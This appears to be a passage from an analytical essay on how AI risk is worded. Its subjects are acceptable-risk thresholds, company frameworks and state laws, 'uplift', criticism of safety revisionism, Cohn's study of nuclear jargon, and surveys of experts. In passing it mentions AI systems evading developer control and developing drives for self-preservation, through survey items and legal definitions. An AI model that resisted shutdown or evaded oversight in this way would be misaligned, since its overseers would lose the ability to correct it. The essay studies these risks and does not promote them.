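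Engineers draw limits of this kind on a graph called an *F/N curve*. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, *N*, and the vertical axis shows the frequency, *F*, of accidents that kill at least that many. The limit slopes downwards because regulators tolerate large accidents less often than small ones. Its position varies widely between regulators. In a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, an accident with 1,000 deaths is acceptable under the British limits for transporting dangerous substances if its yearly chance is one in a million. Under the Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, the same accident is unacceptable if its yearly chance is above one in a billion. The activities differ, but some officials evidently call risks "acceptable" that are a thousand times as high as ones other officials reject.

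Older industries also use euphemisms. American aviation rules describe what most passengers would call a crash as "failure conditions which would prevent continued safe flight and landing". But the rules also limit the probability of these failures to one in a billion per hour of flight, so an engineer who reads the phrase knows how rare a crash has to be.

### A hundred deaths a year, or eight thousand

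Multiplying the probability of an event by the number of deaths it would cause gives the *expected* deaths, which is an average. If an AI system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an event that kills one million people, the expected deaths are 100 per year.

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 = 100 expected deaths a year

Now suppose it has a yearly chance of only 1 in a million of killing all eight billion people alive.

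1/1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000 expected deaths a year

The second event is a hundred times less likely but kills eight thousand times as many people, so its average death toll is eighty times as high. Calculating this average is useful because someone who looked only at the probabilities would worry about the wrong system.

"Expected" is still misleading if read in its everyday sense. In the first example, nobody expects 100 deaths next year, because there are no deaths in 9,999 years out of 10,000 and a million in the other. A country can plan hospitals and pensions around a steady 100 deaths a year, but not around a million in a week. In the second example, 8,000 deaths is not a possible outcome, because the system kills either everybody or nobody. The figure also omits everyone who would otherwise have been born, and it does not account for the view that the end of humanity is worse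 than the sum of the deaths.

The limits used in older industries lead to contradictory conclusions about these two systems. Each person's yearly risk of death averages 1 in 80 million in the first example. In the second it is exactly 1 in a million, the boundary of what British nuclear regulators call broadly acceptable. A limit on the risk to one person would therefore allow the first system, and would reject the second only if it were slightly more dangerous.

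A limit on the risk to groups gives a very different result. HSE's figure of 50 deaths once in 5,000 years averages 0.01 deaths a year. Scaled proportionally, it would allow an accident that killed a million people once in 100 million years, and one that killed everyone once in 800 billion years, nearly sixty times the age of the universe. By this standard, the first system would be 10,000 times too dangerous and the second 800,000 times. The limit applies to a single industrial site and was not designed for extinction, so the exact multiples mean little. But an official who reported only that the second system was "broadly acceptable" to each individual would conceal that everyone would die together.

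The American committee's extra weight for large accidents also widens the gap between the two systems. With an exponent of 1.2, the first system causes about 1,600 weighted deaths a year and the second about 765,000, so the second is nearly five hundred times as bad instead of eighty times.

An average can also hide doubt about the probability itself. Suppose the company is 99 per cent sure that the yearly chance of extinction is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is wrong and the real figure is one in a thousand. The expected deaths rise from 8,000 to nearly 88,000, and more than nine-tenths of them come from the possibility of a mistake. Individual estimates of p(doom) differ by far more than that. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent within ten years is equivalent to over 1 per cent a year, a hundred times the yearly risk to one person that British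 nuclear regulators call unacceptable.

### "Severe", "critical" and "catastrophic"

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines *severe harm* as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches the *High* level if it could make existing ways of causing severe harm more effective, and the *Critical* level if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing a model at either level, and also during development at the Critical level.

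Anthropic calls its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons *CB-1* and *CB-2*. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use known weapons of these kinds. It crosses CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately funded team of experts, to make new ones that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as Covid-19, which killed about seven million people by official counts. An outsider could not learn any of this from the labels. A plainer name for CB-2 would be "could help experts start an epidemic far worse than Covid".

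California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, defines *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user.

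New York's RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm", which began at 100 deaths or serious injuries or a billion dollars of damage. It also prohibited companies from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of such harm. Before the law took effect, legislators amended it to follow California's wording. The amendment lowered the threshold for deaths or serious injuries to more than 50 people, but it also removed the prohibition. In both states the threshold now mainly determines what companies must assess, publish and report, and it does not set a number of deaths above which they must stop.

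Readers who rely only on the adjectives "severe", "catastrophic" and "existential" could rank the harms in the wrong order. An incident that kills 60 people can be catastrophic under California's definition and still fall far short of severe harm under OpenAI's, although most readers would think "catastrophic" the worse of the two. An *existential* catastrophe may kill everyone.

| Threshold | Deaths it counts | Capability it describes | Probability it gives |
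|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear limit for people near a plant | One person's | None | 0.1% of the risk from other accidents |
| UK guidance for a major industrial site | 50 or more | None | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands, including grave injuries | None | None |
| OpenAI, High and Critical | None of their own | Worsening existing routes to severe harm, or opening new ones | None |
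| Anthropic, CB-1 and CB-2 | None | Significant help with known or new weapons | None |
| California and New York, catastrophic risk | More than 50, including serious injuries | Help with weapons, unsupervised crimes or evading control | None |

None of the AI wordings gives a probability. California and HSE set their thresholds at almost the same number of victims, but HSE also specified a frequency. "Foreseeable and material" leaves readers to guess the odds, as Sherman Kent's colleagues did when they wrote "serious possibility".

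The companies could reply that they cannot honestly give a probability. Engineers know how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has comparable records for terrorists who use AI. But people can test a description of what a model can do.

### Uplift

*Uplift* is the difference between what people can do with a model and what they could do without it. The word usually has pleasant associations, which makes it a strange name for helping someone make nerve gas. But it makes a distinction that "help" does not. A chatbot that repeats a page from a chemistry textbook helps the reader, but it provides no uplift if the reader already had the book.

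Koessler and colleagues recommend measuring an added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. They also point out that nobody has settled what to measure it against. Suppose 2 in 1,000 people who try to make a certain weapon succeed with the internet alone, and 6 in 1,000 succeed with company A's model. Company B then releases a model with which 8 in 1,000 succeed. Its uplift is 6 in 1,000 compared with the internet, but only 2 in 1,000 compared with A's model. If every company measures against its latest rival, each can truthfully report a small uplift while more and more people succeed.

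OpenAI's 2025 framework avoids this problem for biological and chemical weapons by comparing a model with the tools available in 2021. But the company reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Koessler and colleagues had warned that companies might behave recklessly partly because they expected their competitors to.

### Khlaaf and Myers West's charge

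In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue that AI developers have taken over the public's decision about how much risk to accept. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought that in a democracy experts should only calculate the risks and society should decide which ones to live with. He considered it a sign of autocracy when experts made that decision themselves. Khlaaf and Myers West say that no public body has agreed how much risk from AI is tolerable, so AI companies and safety organisations have filled the gap, leaving technologists to decide what is tolerable, "including number of deaths".

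Khlaaf and Myers West use the term *safety revisionism* for keeping the established terms of safety engineering but replacing their definitions. One of their examples is the *safety case*, which traditionally means a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific environment. The argument has to meet a limit set independently of it. They object that Google DeepMind's framework instead derives a target from the safety case itself.

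They also criticise proposed safety cases for claiming that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe" without specifying how large or how likely. They contrast this with the *safety integrity levels* used in industry. At the highest level, a protective system may fail between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 times that it is needed, while at the lowest it may fail up to 1 in 10 times. An engineer can try to show that a system misses such a target. If a company uses the term "safety case" without a target, officials who know the traditional meaning may believe that it has met a standard that does not exist. This resembles what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting, except that the people most likely to be misled are specialists.

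The historical contrast is less sharp than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest. Starr himself recommended limits for nuclear power, with a maximum of about one death a year for every 10,000 people. The first trial numbers for American reactors also came from a committee of experts, who knew their work was what the NRC history calls a "predominantly social and political task". The nuclear process was more democratic because the experts gave their numbers to a public body, which asked for comments and changed the numbers. An AI company that writes and revises its own framework has no public body above it to do this.

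Their account of who is responsible is also too broad. They write that proponents of AI safety use the fear of an arms race and "existential" risks to speed up the military's adoption of AI. That may describe some companies, but Yudkowsky wants a worldwide ban on training large models. They also regard existential risk as speculative, so a reader who takes it seriously will not accept every step of their argument. Such a reader can still accept their complaint about who decides, which would be at least as serious if the decision concerned eight billion lives.

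### Safety and alignment

One of the redefined words is "safety". In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) defines it as preventing a system from harming its surroundings. She treats alignment with human values, by contrast, as one kind of requirement about what the system is meant to do. In her example, the designers of a self-driving car might require it to move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement would add that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or swerve sharply.

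An AI system that does exactly what its owner intends may still hurt people, just as a car that works as intended can still cause a pile-up. The owner may intend the harm, or nobody may have thought about the side effects. A company that reports progress on alignment as progress on safety may therefore have said nothing about these dangers. Khlaaf thinks developers have been able to "abdicate safety" by treating a system as safe if it does what they intended.

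The AI field's use of "safety" may also have harmed the word's reputation. In February 2025 the American vice-president, J. D. Vance, said that the AI future would be won by building things such as "reliable power plants", not by "hand-wringing about safety". Khlaaf and Myers West point out that safety engineering is what makes power plants reliable. They think he could praise reliable plants while dismissing safety because people in AI had detached the word from its older meaning. But Vance may have been rejecting regulation in general, whatever "safety" meant to him.

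Khlaaf goes too far when she concludes that alignment should not count as part of safety. Her own account of safety includes failures that arise while a system is trying to meet its makers' intentions. If a superintelligence would kill everyone because its aims differed from those intentions, aligning it would be a safety measure by any sensible definition. Aligning a system is one way to make it safer, but it doesn't remove other dangers, so an aligned model is not necessarily safe.

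### The reply that an unstated threshold is still a threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies cannot avoid setting risk thresholds. This answers the kind of objection that Khlaaf and Myers West might seem to imply, that companies should stop setting them. Whenever a company releases a model, it accepts some level of risk, such as a 0.01 per cent increase in the chance that somebody obtains a biological weapon. A company that refuses to name a limit has still chosen one, but nobody outside the company can see what it is.

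They give several reasons for stating a limit in terms of likelihood and harm. A company that chooses the number in advance will find it harder to persuade itself later that whatever its tests showed was fine. The same unit, such as expected deaths, can apply to both cyberattacks and biological weapons, so that the company doesn't overspend on the smaller danger. Such a limit also concerns harm to people, whereas a capability threshold may concern an ability that turns out to be harmless.

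But they concede that estimates of the risk from AI are very unreliable, and that a numerical limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using the numbers mainly to help set capability thresholds, along with expert judgement and other considerations.

In an invented example, a company decides to accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that its model helps somebody kill a million people. It assumes that 20 groups a year would try to make a suitable weapon, and that one in ten of the groups that succeeded would manage to use it on that scale. The model must then give each group less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of making the weapon (1/10,000 ÷ 20 ÷ 1/10). The company's testers identify the abilities that would push the chance above this limit, and those abilities become the capability threshold. If 200 groups would try, the limit falls to 1 in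 200,000. A threshold such as "can significantly help a novice" therefore depends on an unstated guess about how many people want to commit mass murder, which the company has to write down to do the calculation.

Companies had not generally done this by the end of 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores Amazon's framework at 25 per cent on whether it defines, at least in words, how much risk the company will tolerate. The reviewers found no explicit statement and could only infer a tolerance from capability thresholds, such as one for "material uplift" towards weapons of mass destruction. They recommend that Amazon state the maximum risk it will accept for each danger, preferably as a probability and a severity, and keep this separate from the signs it monitors.

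Even the word "risk" leaves room for evasion. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, compare two international standards. One defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, including good effects. The other defines it as the probability and severity of harm to people. A company that follows the first can put a delayed product and a deadly epidemic on the same list, because both would affect its objectives. In Cohn's terms, the reference point is the company. Ziosi and colleagues mostly follow the second standard because they think the main aim should be protecting human life. They also say "risk mitigation" instead of the broader "risk treatment", because an organisation can "treat" a risk by buying insurance or accepting it, neither of which makes anyone safer.

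Stating thresholds as numbers also shows how separate limits add up. American regulators used to allow rocket launches a risk of 30 in a million from each of debris, toxic gas and blast. They later replaced these limits with a single limit of 1 in 10,000, about the same total. AI companies each have their own thresholds, and nobody adds them up. If five companies each accepted a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing a million people from each of three dangers, the combined average would be about 1,500 deaths a year, compared with 100 for one company and one danger.

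This answers the objection to stating thresholds, but not the objection to who states them. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the "most legitimate" people to define the limits, so they agree with Khlaaf and Myers West on the main point but differ over what companies should do until regulators act. Publishing a number would at least let the public object to it, as James Newman could object to Kahn's table because Kahn had printed the number of deaths. The danger is that regulators will later start from the industry's number.

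### Who does the accepting

"Acceptable" means that somebody could accept the risk, but the word does not identify them. At least three groups are usually involved: the people who estimate the risk, those who decide to take it, and those who may die. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide, with oversight from a committee of the board. If the leaders call a model's remaining risk acceptable, they mean it is acceptable to them. The people who might die have not accepted it, and most have never heard of the framework. Like the strategists, the speaker takes the viewpoint of whoever uses the technology.

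"Tolerable" is somewhat better. HSE describes a tolerable risk as one that people will put up with in return for particular benefits, provided they are confident that the risk is worth taking and that somebody is properly controlling it. A person who tolerates a noisy neighbour may still want less noise. The word therefore prompts a listener to ask what the benefits are, who receives them and who is controlling the risk. But an official can call a risk tolerable without consulting anybody who has to tolerate it. HSE does say that decisions should reflect the values of society at large, and the UK government's *Managing risks to the public* tells decision makers to take explicit steps to involve the public and find out what worries people and why.

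"Intolerable", the word in the Seoul commitments, sounds the firmest of the three. The companies promised to set out the thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. A company that judges its own safeguards adequate can therefore conclude that the risk is tolerable. The passive "deemed" also obscures the fact that the companies make this judgment, though under the commitments they should seek the views of trusted outsiders, including their governments where appropriate.

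Naming the people who accepted a risk would make the statement clearer than replacing the word "acceptable" would. Instead of "The residual risk is acceptable", a company could write, "Our executives decided to release this model. They think it might help somebody kill thousands of people, they do not know how likely that is, and they believe the benefits justify the risk." Executives who found this too embarrassing to publish could still defend the decision, but they would have to give their reasons.

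Even a regulator could not speak for everyone concerned. The American nuclear limits cover people living within one or ten miles of a plant, who can vote for the Congress that oversees the Commission. Koessler and colleagues think a limit for AI may have to cover harm anywhere in the world, because companies provide their models globally. California's legislators answer to Californians, but an epidemic started with the help of a Californian model could kill people in Nairobi or Lima, who had no part in choosing the number 50.

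## What happens to people who speak plainly

Nuclear strategists treated Cohn as ignorant for speaking plain English, even though her questions were well informed. She asked why the United States needed bombers and land-based missiles when no enemy could find its submarines, and why its planners prepared for everything the Soviet Union could do instead of trying to judge what it intended to do. She had long believed that one of the main functions of an expert language is to exclude outsiders from the conversation.

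People who discuss AI risk might shut someone out for not knowing the vocabulary, or for knowing it and saying something unwelcome, as the word "peace" was among the nuclear strategists Carol Cohn studied. Researchers have measured who knows the AI vocabulary, but nobody appears to have repeated Cohn's experiment by asking AI experts the same question in jargon and in plain English and comparing their responses.

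### Who knows the words

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he emailed. Two-thirds were academics, 16 per cent worked in industry and 9 per cent were AI safety researchers. He asked how well they knew four terms from AI safety.

| Term | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew it fairly well or well |
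|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | How to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than they are | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of systems with different goals to seek the same means, such as staying switched on | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

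Only 21 per cent of the survey's respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or well, a figure the abstract wrongly gives as the share who had heard of it. Specialists are often unfamiliar with terms from outside their own area, and 41 per cent of the respondents barely knew "Markov random fields", an advanced topic in machine learning. The safety researchers tended to know such terms less well than their colleagues did, so each group was unfamiliar with some of the other's vocabulary.

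Just over half of respondents accepted the idea behind "instrumental convergence" when they read it in plainer words, agreeing that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI systems. If the same people answered both questions, at least 14 per cent of them agreed with the idea while barely knowing its name.

In Field's survey, people who knew AI safety terms were more worried about AI risk. Only 15 per cent of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI risk may come from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who are already worried have more reason to learn the terms. The survey also included safety researchers, who are likely to be both worried and familiar with the vocabulary, and their presence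 would produce a link even if the words had no effect on anyone. The links are also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate catastrophic risks, so it accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation.

One of the survey's phrases may make expert opinion look more united than it is. About 77 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about "catastrophic risks", but 42 per cent agreed that human-level AI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field did not say how many deaths make a catastrophe, so a respondent thinking of a failed power grid and one thinking of human extinction could both agree with the first statement.

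### Two groups that kept each other out

The vocabulary spread through a fairly small group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) calls this group an *epistemic culture*, meaning that its members share habits for producing knowledge and deciding what counts as knowledge. The paper traces the group to the ideas of existential risk, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. According to the paper, the group passes on its concepts through career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student who takes the advice, reads the forums and enters the competitions is likely to learn to state the problem in the group's terms, much as the nuclear strategists' students did.

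Ahmed and colleagues studied only this community, so they cannot show whether it is more closed than other academic fields. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* gives some examples of how it can be closed. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers publish their work, even people who work on alignment professionally have to earn the trust of existing members, for instance by posting good work on LessWrong. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish through the usual machine learning conferences. One reason they gave was that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

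But until recently, academics were the ones keeping AI safety researchers out. Krueger says most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe", and the researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. Cohn's strategists, by contrast, advised the government that owned the weapons, and critics had to speak the strategists' language to get that government to listen. Someone who talked about instrumental convergence in 2012 had no comparable influence, and in many computer science departments the term would probably have lowered her standing.

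The comparison has become closer as people from this community have taken jobs in AI companies and government. A legislator may now need someone who speaks the language to explain a company's safety framework. But the companies also have lawyers and lobbyists who use ordinary political vocabulary, so critics of AI who don't know terms like "takeoff" can still reach the people in power.

### The physicist who noticed the word "only"

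*Wars, Wimps, and Women* (Cohn, 1993) retells a story from a physicist who had worked on models of nuclear attacks. When he and his colleagues changed some assumptions, their estimate of immediate deaths fell from 36 million to 30 million. The others nodded and said that this was great, only 30 million. He suddenly heard what they were saying and blurted out that these were 30 million human beings. Nobody spoke or even looked at him. He told Cohn that it was awful and that he "felt like a woman". Afterwards he took care never to say anything like that again.

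The physicist knew the vocabulary as well as anybody in the room, so ignorance cannot explain the silence. Cohn attributes it to what she calls *gender discourse*, a set of paired ideas, such as reason and emotion or abstraction and particular people, in which people associate the first with men and value it more. A man who mentions the dead has moved to the side associated with women, and his colleagues may doubt his judgement before considering his point. If he expects this reaction, he learns to say nothing, and he may eventually stop noticing the deaths.

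*The Limiting Language of Nuclear Strategists*, by Rofer, recounts another episode from the same essay. Cohn was called a wimp after her team refused to use its nuclear weapons in a war game, and she felt that her political and moral reasons for the decision "just disappeared". *The Language of Nuclear Weapons*, a student essay by Francis, repeats Cohn's example of an American defence intellectual who called some West German politicians "limp-dicked wimps". The politicians were worried that their voters would oppose new missiles, a practical concern unrelated to their manhood.

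Francis explains that Cohn did not expect hiring more women to solve the problem, because women who join the profession have to talk the same way to be taken seriously. Cohn also denied that masculinity fully explains how these men thought about war. She found many ways of understanding them that had little or nothing to do with gender.

### Gender and AI risk

Nobody seems to have looked for this pattern in discussions of AI risk, and some of what is known does not fit it. Many of the best-known people who publicly warn that AI could kill everyone are men, including Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky, and they remain prominent voices on the subject. But they usually present the deaths as the conclusion of an argument about technology. The physicist expressed horror at a number his colleagues already knew, without offering an argument, and it is not clear how a meeting of AI researchers would react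 to that.

Some insults in the AI debate suggest weakness. People who want faster progress call their opponents "decels", which is short for "decelerationists" and echoes "incel", a word for men who resent having no sexual partner. Vice-President Vance's phrase "hand-wringing about safety" also makes worry sound feeble. These are only examples, and nobody has measured how often people use such language or whether it silences anyone.

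Women are more visible among critics of the harm that AI already does, such as biased hiring software. In *AI Risks* (2023), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders observe that many leaders of this group are women, people of colour or LGBTQ, though they admit they have no census. One of them is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team. Schneier and Sanders write that Google dismissed her for pointing out the risks of ever-larger language models, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Her case suggests that plain criticism can put a person's job at risk, but it doesn't show that her gender or her choice of words was decisive.

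Figures on how many women work in AI safety are hard to find. Transformer calls it a "small, homogeneous community" but doesn't give the number of women in it. Field told his respondents that he was not collecting personal information, so his survey cannot show whether men and women differ in their knowledge of the vocabulary or their fears.

The evidence on general attitudes to AI is better. For a report published in April 2025, the Pew Research Center asked 1,013 American AI experts what effect AI would have on the United States over the next twenty years. Among these experts, 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women expected a positive effect. In Pew's survey of the public, 22 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women did. These answers concern AI as a whole, so they do not show that women are more worried about extinction.

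The gap resembles a 1994 finding by James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz that white men rated a wide range of hazards as less risky than other Americans did. About 30 per cent of the white men gave especially low ratings and accounted for most of the difference. If AI companies employ many people like them, their staff may overestimate how much risk everyone else would accept. That is a guess, and it concerns who makes the decisions more than how they talk.

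Researchers could test Cohn's account more directly by showing AI experts a warning and asking them to rate the writer's competence. The same warning would appear under a man's or a woman's name, and would be written either as a probability or as a sentence about people dying. If Cohn's account applies to AI, the sentence about people dying should lower the ratings of both men and women.

### Is "don't build it" like "peace"?

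The word Cohn could not say was "peace", which was unwelcome because it suggested ending the arms race rather than managing it. The closest equivalent in AI is the proposal that nobody should build superintelligence. "Extinction" is a weaker parallel, because the strategists did have words for mass death, however bland.

Until late 2022, people who feared AI rarely proposed slowing its development. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, wrote that strategies for actively slowing AI had "historically been dismissed and ignored" by people worried about extinction. She found this strange, since anyone who fears that a machine will kill everybody might at least consider not building it. Some people thought that slowing AI was impossible, and others worried about antagonising AI researchers. The second concern is closer to what Cohn described, because it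 is about how speakers will look to people whose respect they need. But Grace was giving her own impression, and people who thought slowing AI was impossible had a good reason not to discuss it, even if nobody would have mocked them.

If there was a taboo, it weakened quickly. In March 2023, three months after Grace's essay, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* went further a week later, and the next day a reporter at a White House briefing quoted its prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed, partly at the reporter's deadpan delivery. By October 2025 Hinton and Bengio, who could not be dismissed as ignorant of the technology, had signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence.

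Experts can also express the idea anonymously. Field asked when people should build AI that is better at science than the best human scientists, and offered "We should never build AGI" as one of four answers. Some respondents chose it, but most of the safety researchers preferred "eventually, but not soon". They may have done so because they value what such a system could do, so their answer is not evidence that they were afraid to say "never".

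Speaking plainly can be riskier inside an AI company. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff combed through papers and blog posts for anything that might make the company look bad. He said this influenced which projects people were willing to begin. A former researcher there said there was a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides. Both accounts come from people who have left the same company, but the pressure they describe would apply even to a paper written in jargon.

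The leaders of AI companies do talk about catastrophe. According to Transformer, they argue that the technology is dangerous, so careful people like themselves must build it before somebody worse does. By this reasoning, the more vividly a company describes the danger, the stronger its case for going ahead. So being free to talk about extinction does not guarantee that people who say "don't build it" will be heard.

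### "Pause", "stop" and "pace"

People who want AI companies to slow down or stop have used several verbs, which differ in what they imply about starting again.

| Appeal | What would stop | When it could start again |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Yudkowsky in *Time*, March 2023 | All large training runs, everywhere | No date |
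| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | After broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |

"Pause" is the mildest word in these appeals, because a pause ends. But the March 2023 letter specified exactly who should pause (all AI laboratories), what they should pause and for how long, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not act. The signatories added that they did not want to halt AI development in general. Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. His phrase, "shut it all down", is much harder to misunderstand. No leading company announced a six-month pause in response to either appeal.

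The signatories of the 2025 statement called for a "prohibition" that could be lifted once there was scientific consensus and strong public support, although the word sounds final. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, explained that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory might sincerely call it a ban. Both would be partly right, since the statement would forbid companies to build superintelligence now but allow it once those conditions were met. It doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how large a majority of the public would count as strong support.

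In the title of the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", "the frontier" means the most advanced AI systems. To pace something is to control its speed, as runners do so that they can reach the finish, so using the word suggests that the work will continue. "Pacing" can mean anything from a delay of a few weeks to a wait of many years. This makes it easier for people who disagree to sign the same letter, and harder to show later that a company has broken its promise.

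The words "pace" and "pause" can soften a demand, but they don't hide deaths. The softer demand may be exactly what the speaker wants. Someone who thinks companies should build superintelligence slowly and carefully is being accurate when she says "pace". The word would be a euphemism only if she really thought they should never build it.

### People who name extinction on purpose

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and went on to class that risk with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center explained that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks of AI, and that a short statement might help. It was trying to remove the kind of penalty the physicist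 had faced.

The sentence names the worst outcome unmistakably, but it is much less plain about what anyone should do. "Mitigating" a risk means reducing it by any method and any amount, and "from AI" doesn't mention the companies that build AI. This vagueness is probably why the heads of those companies could sign it. Fewer of them would have signed a sentence that said "our companies might kill everyone, so we should stop."

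Around the same time, Yudkowsky and others began to call their cause "AI notkilleveryoneism". They felt that "AI safety" and "alignment" had come to include things like keeping chatbots polite, and they wanted a name whose meaning nobody could broaden. The name is a clumsy joke, but unlike "p(doom)" it describes the feared event. It also sets a modest aim, since a future in which AI governs everybody harshly but kills nobody would satisfy it.

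The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is close to a complete, plain statement of the risk. Only "it" needs explaining, by which the book means superintelligence built with anything like present methods and understanding. The title leaves out that condition about methods and understanding. It also expresses no doubt, so a reader who puts the chance of such a disaster at 5 per cent would understand the title perfectly and think it false.

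Some campaigners who fear superintelligence prefer to talk about unemployment, terrorists who use chatbots or the water that data centres consume. In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares gives four reasons for speaking plainly instead. He thinks that these "sanitized arguments" are dishonest and that people notice, because someone arguing from a worry she considers secondary will make arguments that do not quite fit together. He also thinks that the caution is unnecessary, that measures against fake videos or terrorism will not stop anyone from building superintelligence, and that there may be too little time to introduce the public to the subject gradually.

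The ambiguity of the softer phrases supports the argument from honesty. Someone who hears that "we could lose control of AI" may think of employers and governments using software that ordinary people have no say in. She may then agree with a campaigner who means that machines could overpower humanity. Both will believe they share a concern until they have to choose a law to support.

Soares bases his claim that caution is unnecessary on his own conversations. At one dinner where people who were "concerned about AI" brought up terrorism, an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe everyone out, perhaps within three years. Soares also quotes favourable comments on the book from former national security officials, including Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who doubts that AI is on course to cause extinction but still thinks the book's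 proposals deserve serious consideration. His response shows that a blunt claim need not drive away people who disagree with it. But officials who thought the subject absurd were less likely to come to dinner or praise the book, so these examples cannot show how a typical official would respond.

The argument about the wrong remedies depends on whether superintelligence would kill everyone. A person who thinks engineered pandemics are more likely has no reason to consider terrorism a distraction. Soares's own language is not always exact either. He calls the competition between AI companies a "suicide race", which makes the people who would die sound like participants, though almost none of them have joined it.

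### Alarmism and its audiences

Schneier and Sanders make the opposite charge, that talk of extinction is alarmist. They accept that the people who warn of it "mean the words they use", but call them "doomsayers" and compare their predictions to prophecy. Their main complaint is that frightening stories about the future distract from harm AI is already doing. They also cite the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who thinks people will see any existential danger coming and have time to respond. That is a claim about takeoff speed, and calling someone a doomsayer is not evidence for or against it.

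Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the complaint that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants across the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about present harms. In every group, people worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

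This is strong evidence against the idea that worrying about one risk makes readers worry less about others. It is weaker evidence about politics, where time is limited. A legislative committee that spends its only hearing on superintelligence has no time for biased hiring software, whatever its members feel about both. The experiments also measured opinions soon after people read a few headlines, and years of such headlines might have a different effect.

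Experts may be harder to persuade than the public. Field randomly assigned his respondents one of four readings: a passage on alignment by Stuart Russell, an older warning by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention extinction. He measured their beliefs before and after. Concern rose slightly, but the differences were too small to show that any reading had an effect. Readers seemed to find Russell's passage the most convincing. One respondent complained about "the usual dramatic narrativization of events", which suggests that vivid writing can irritate people who want data. Only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 per reading, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect.

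Research on other subjects gives campaigners some reassurance. In a 2015 review of experiments with more than 27,000 participants, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues found that frightening messages changed attitudes and behaviour in the intended direction by an average of about 0.29 standard deviations. The messages worked better when they also told people how to avoid the danger, and the reviewers found no circumstances in which they backfired. Most of the messages concerned things individuals can do themselves, such as giving up smoking. A reader told that a company might kill everyone has no equally simple way to protect herself, which is a reason to add a demand such as "stop" to the warning.

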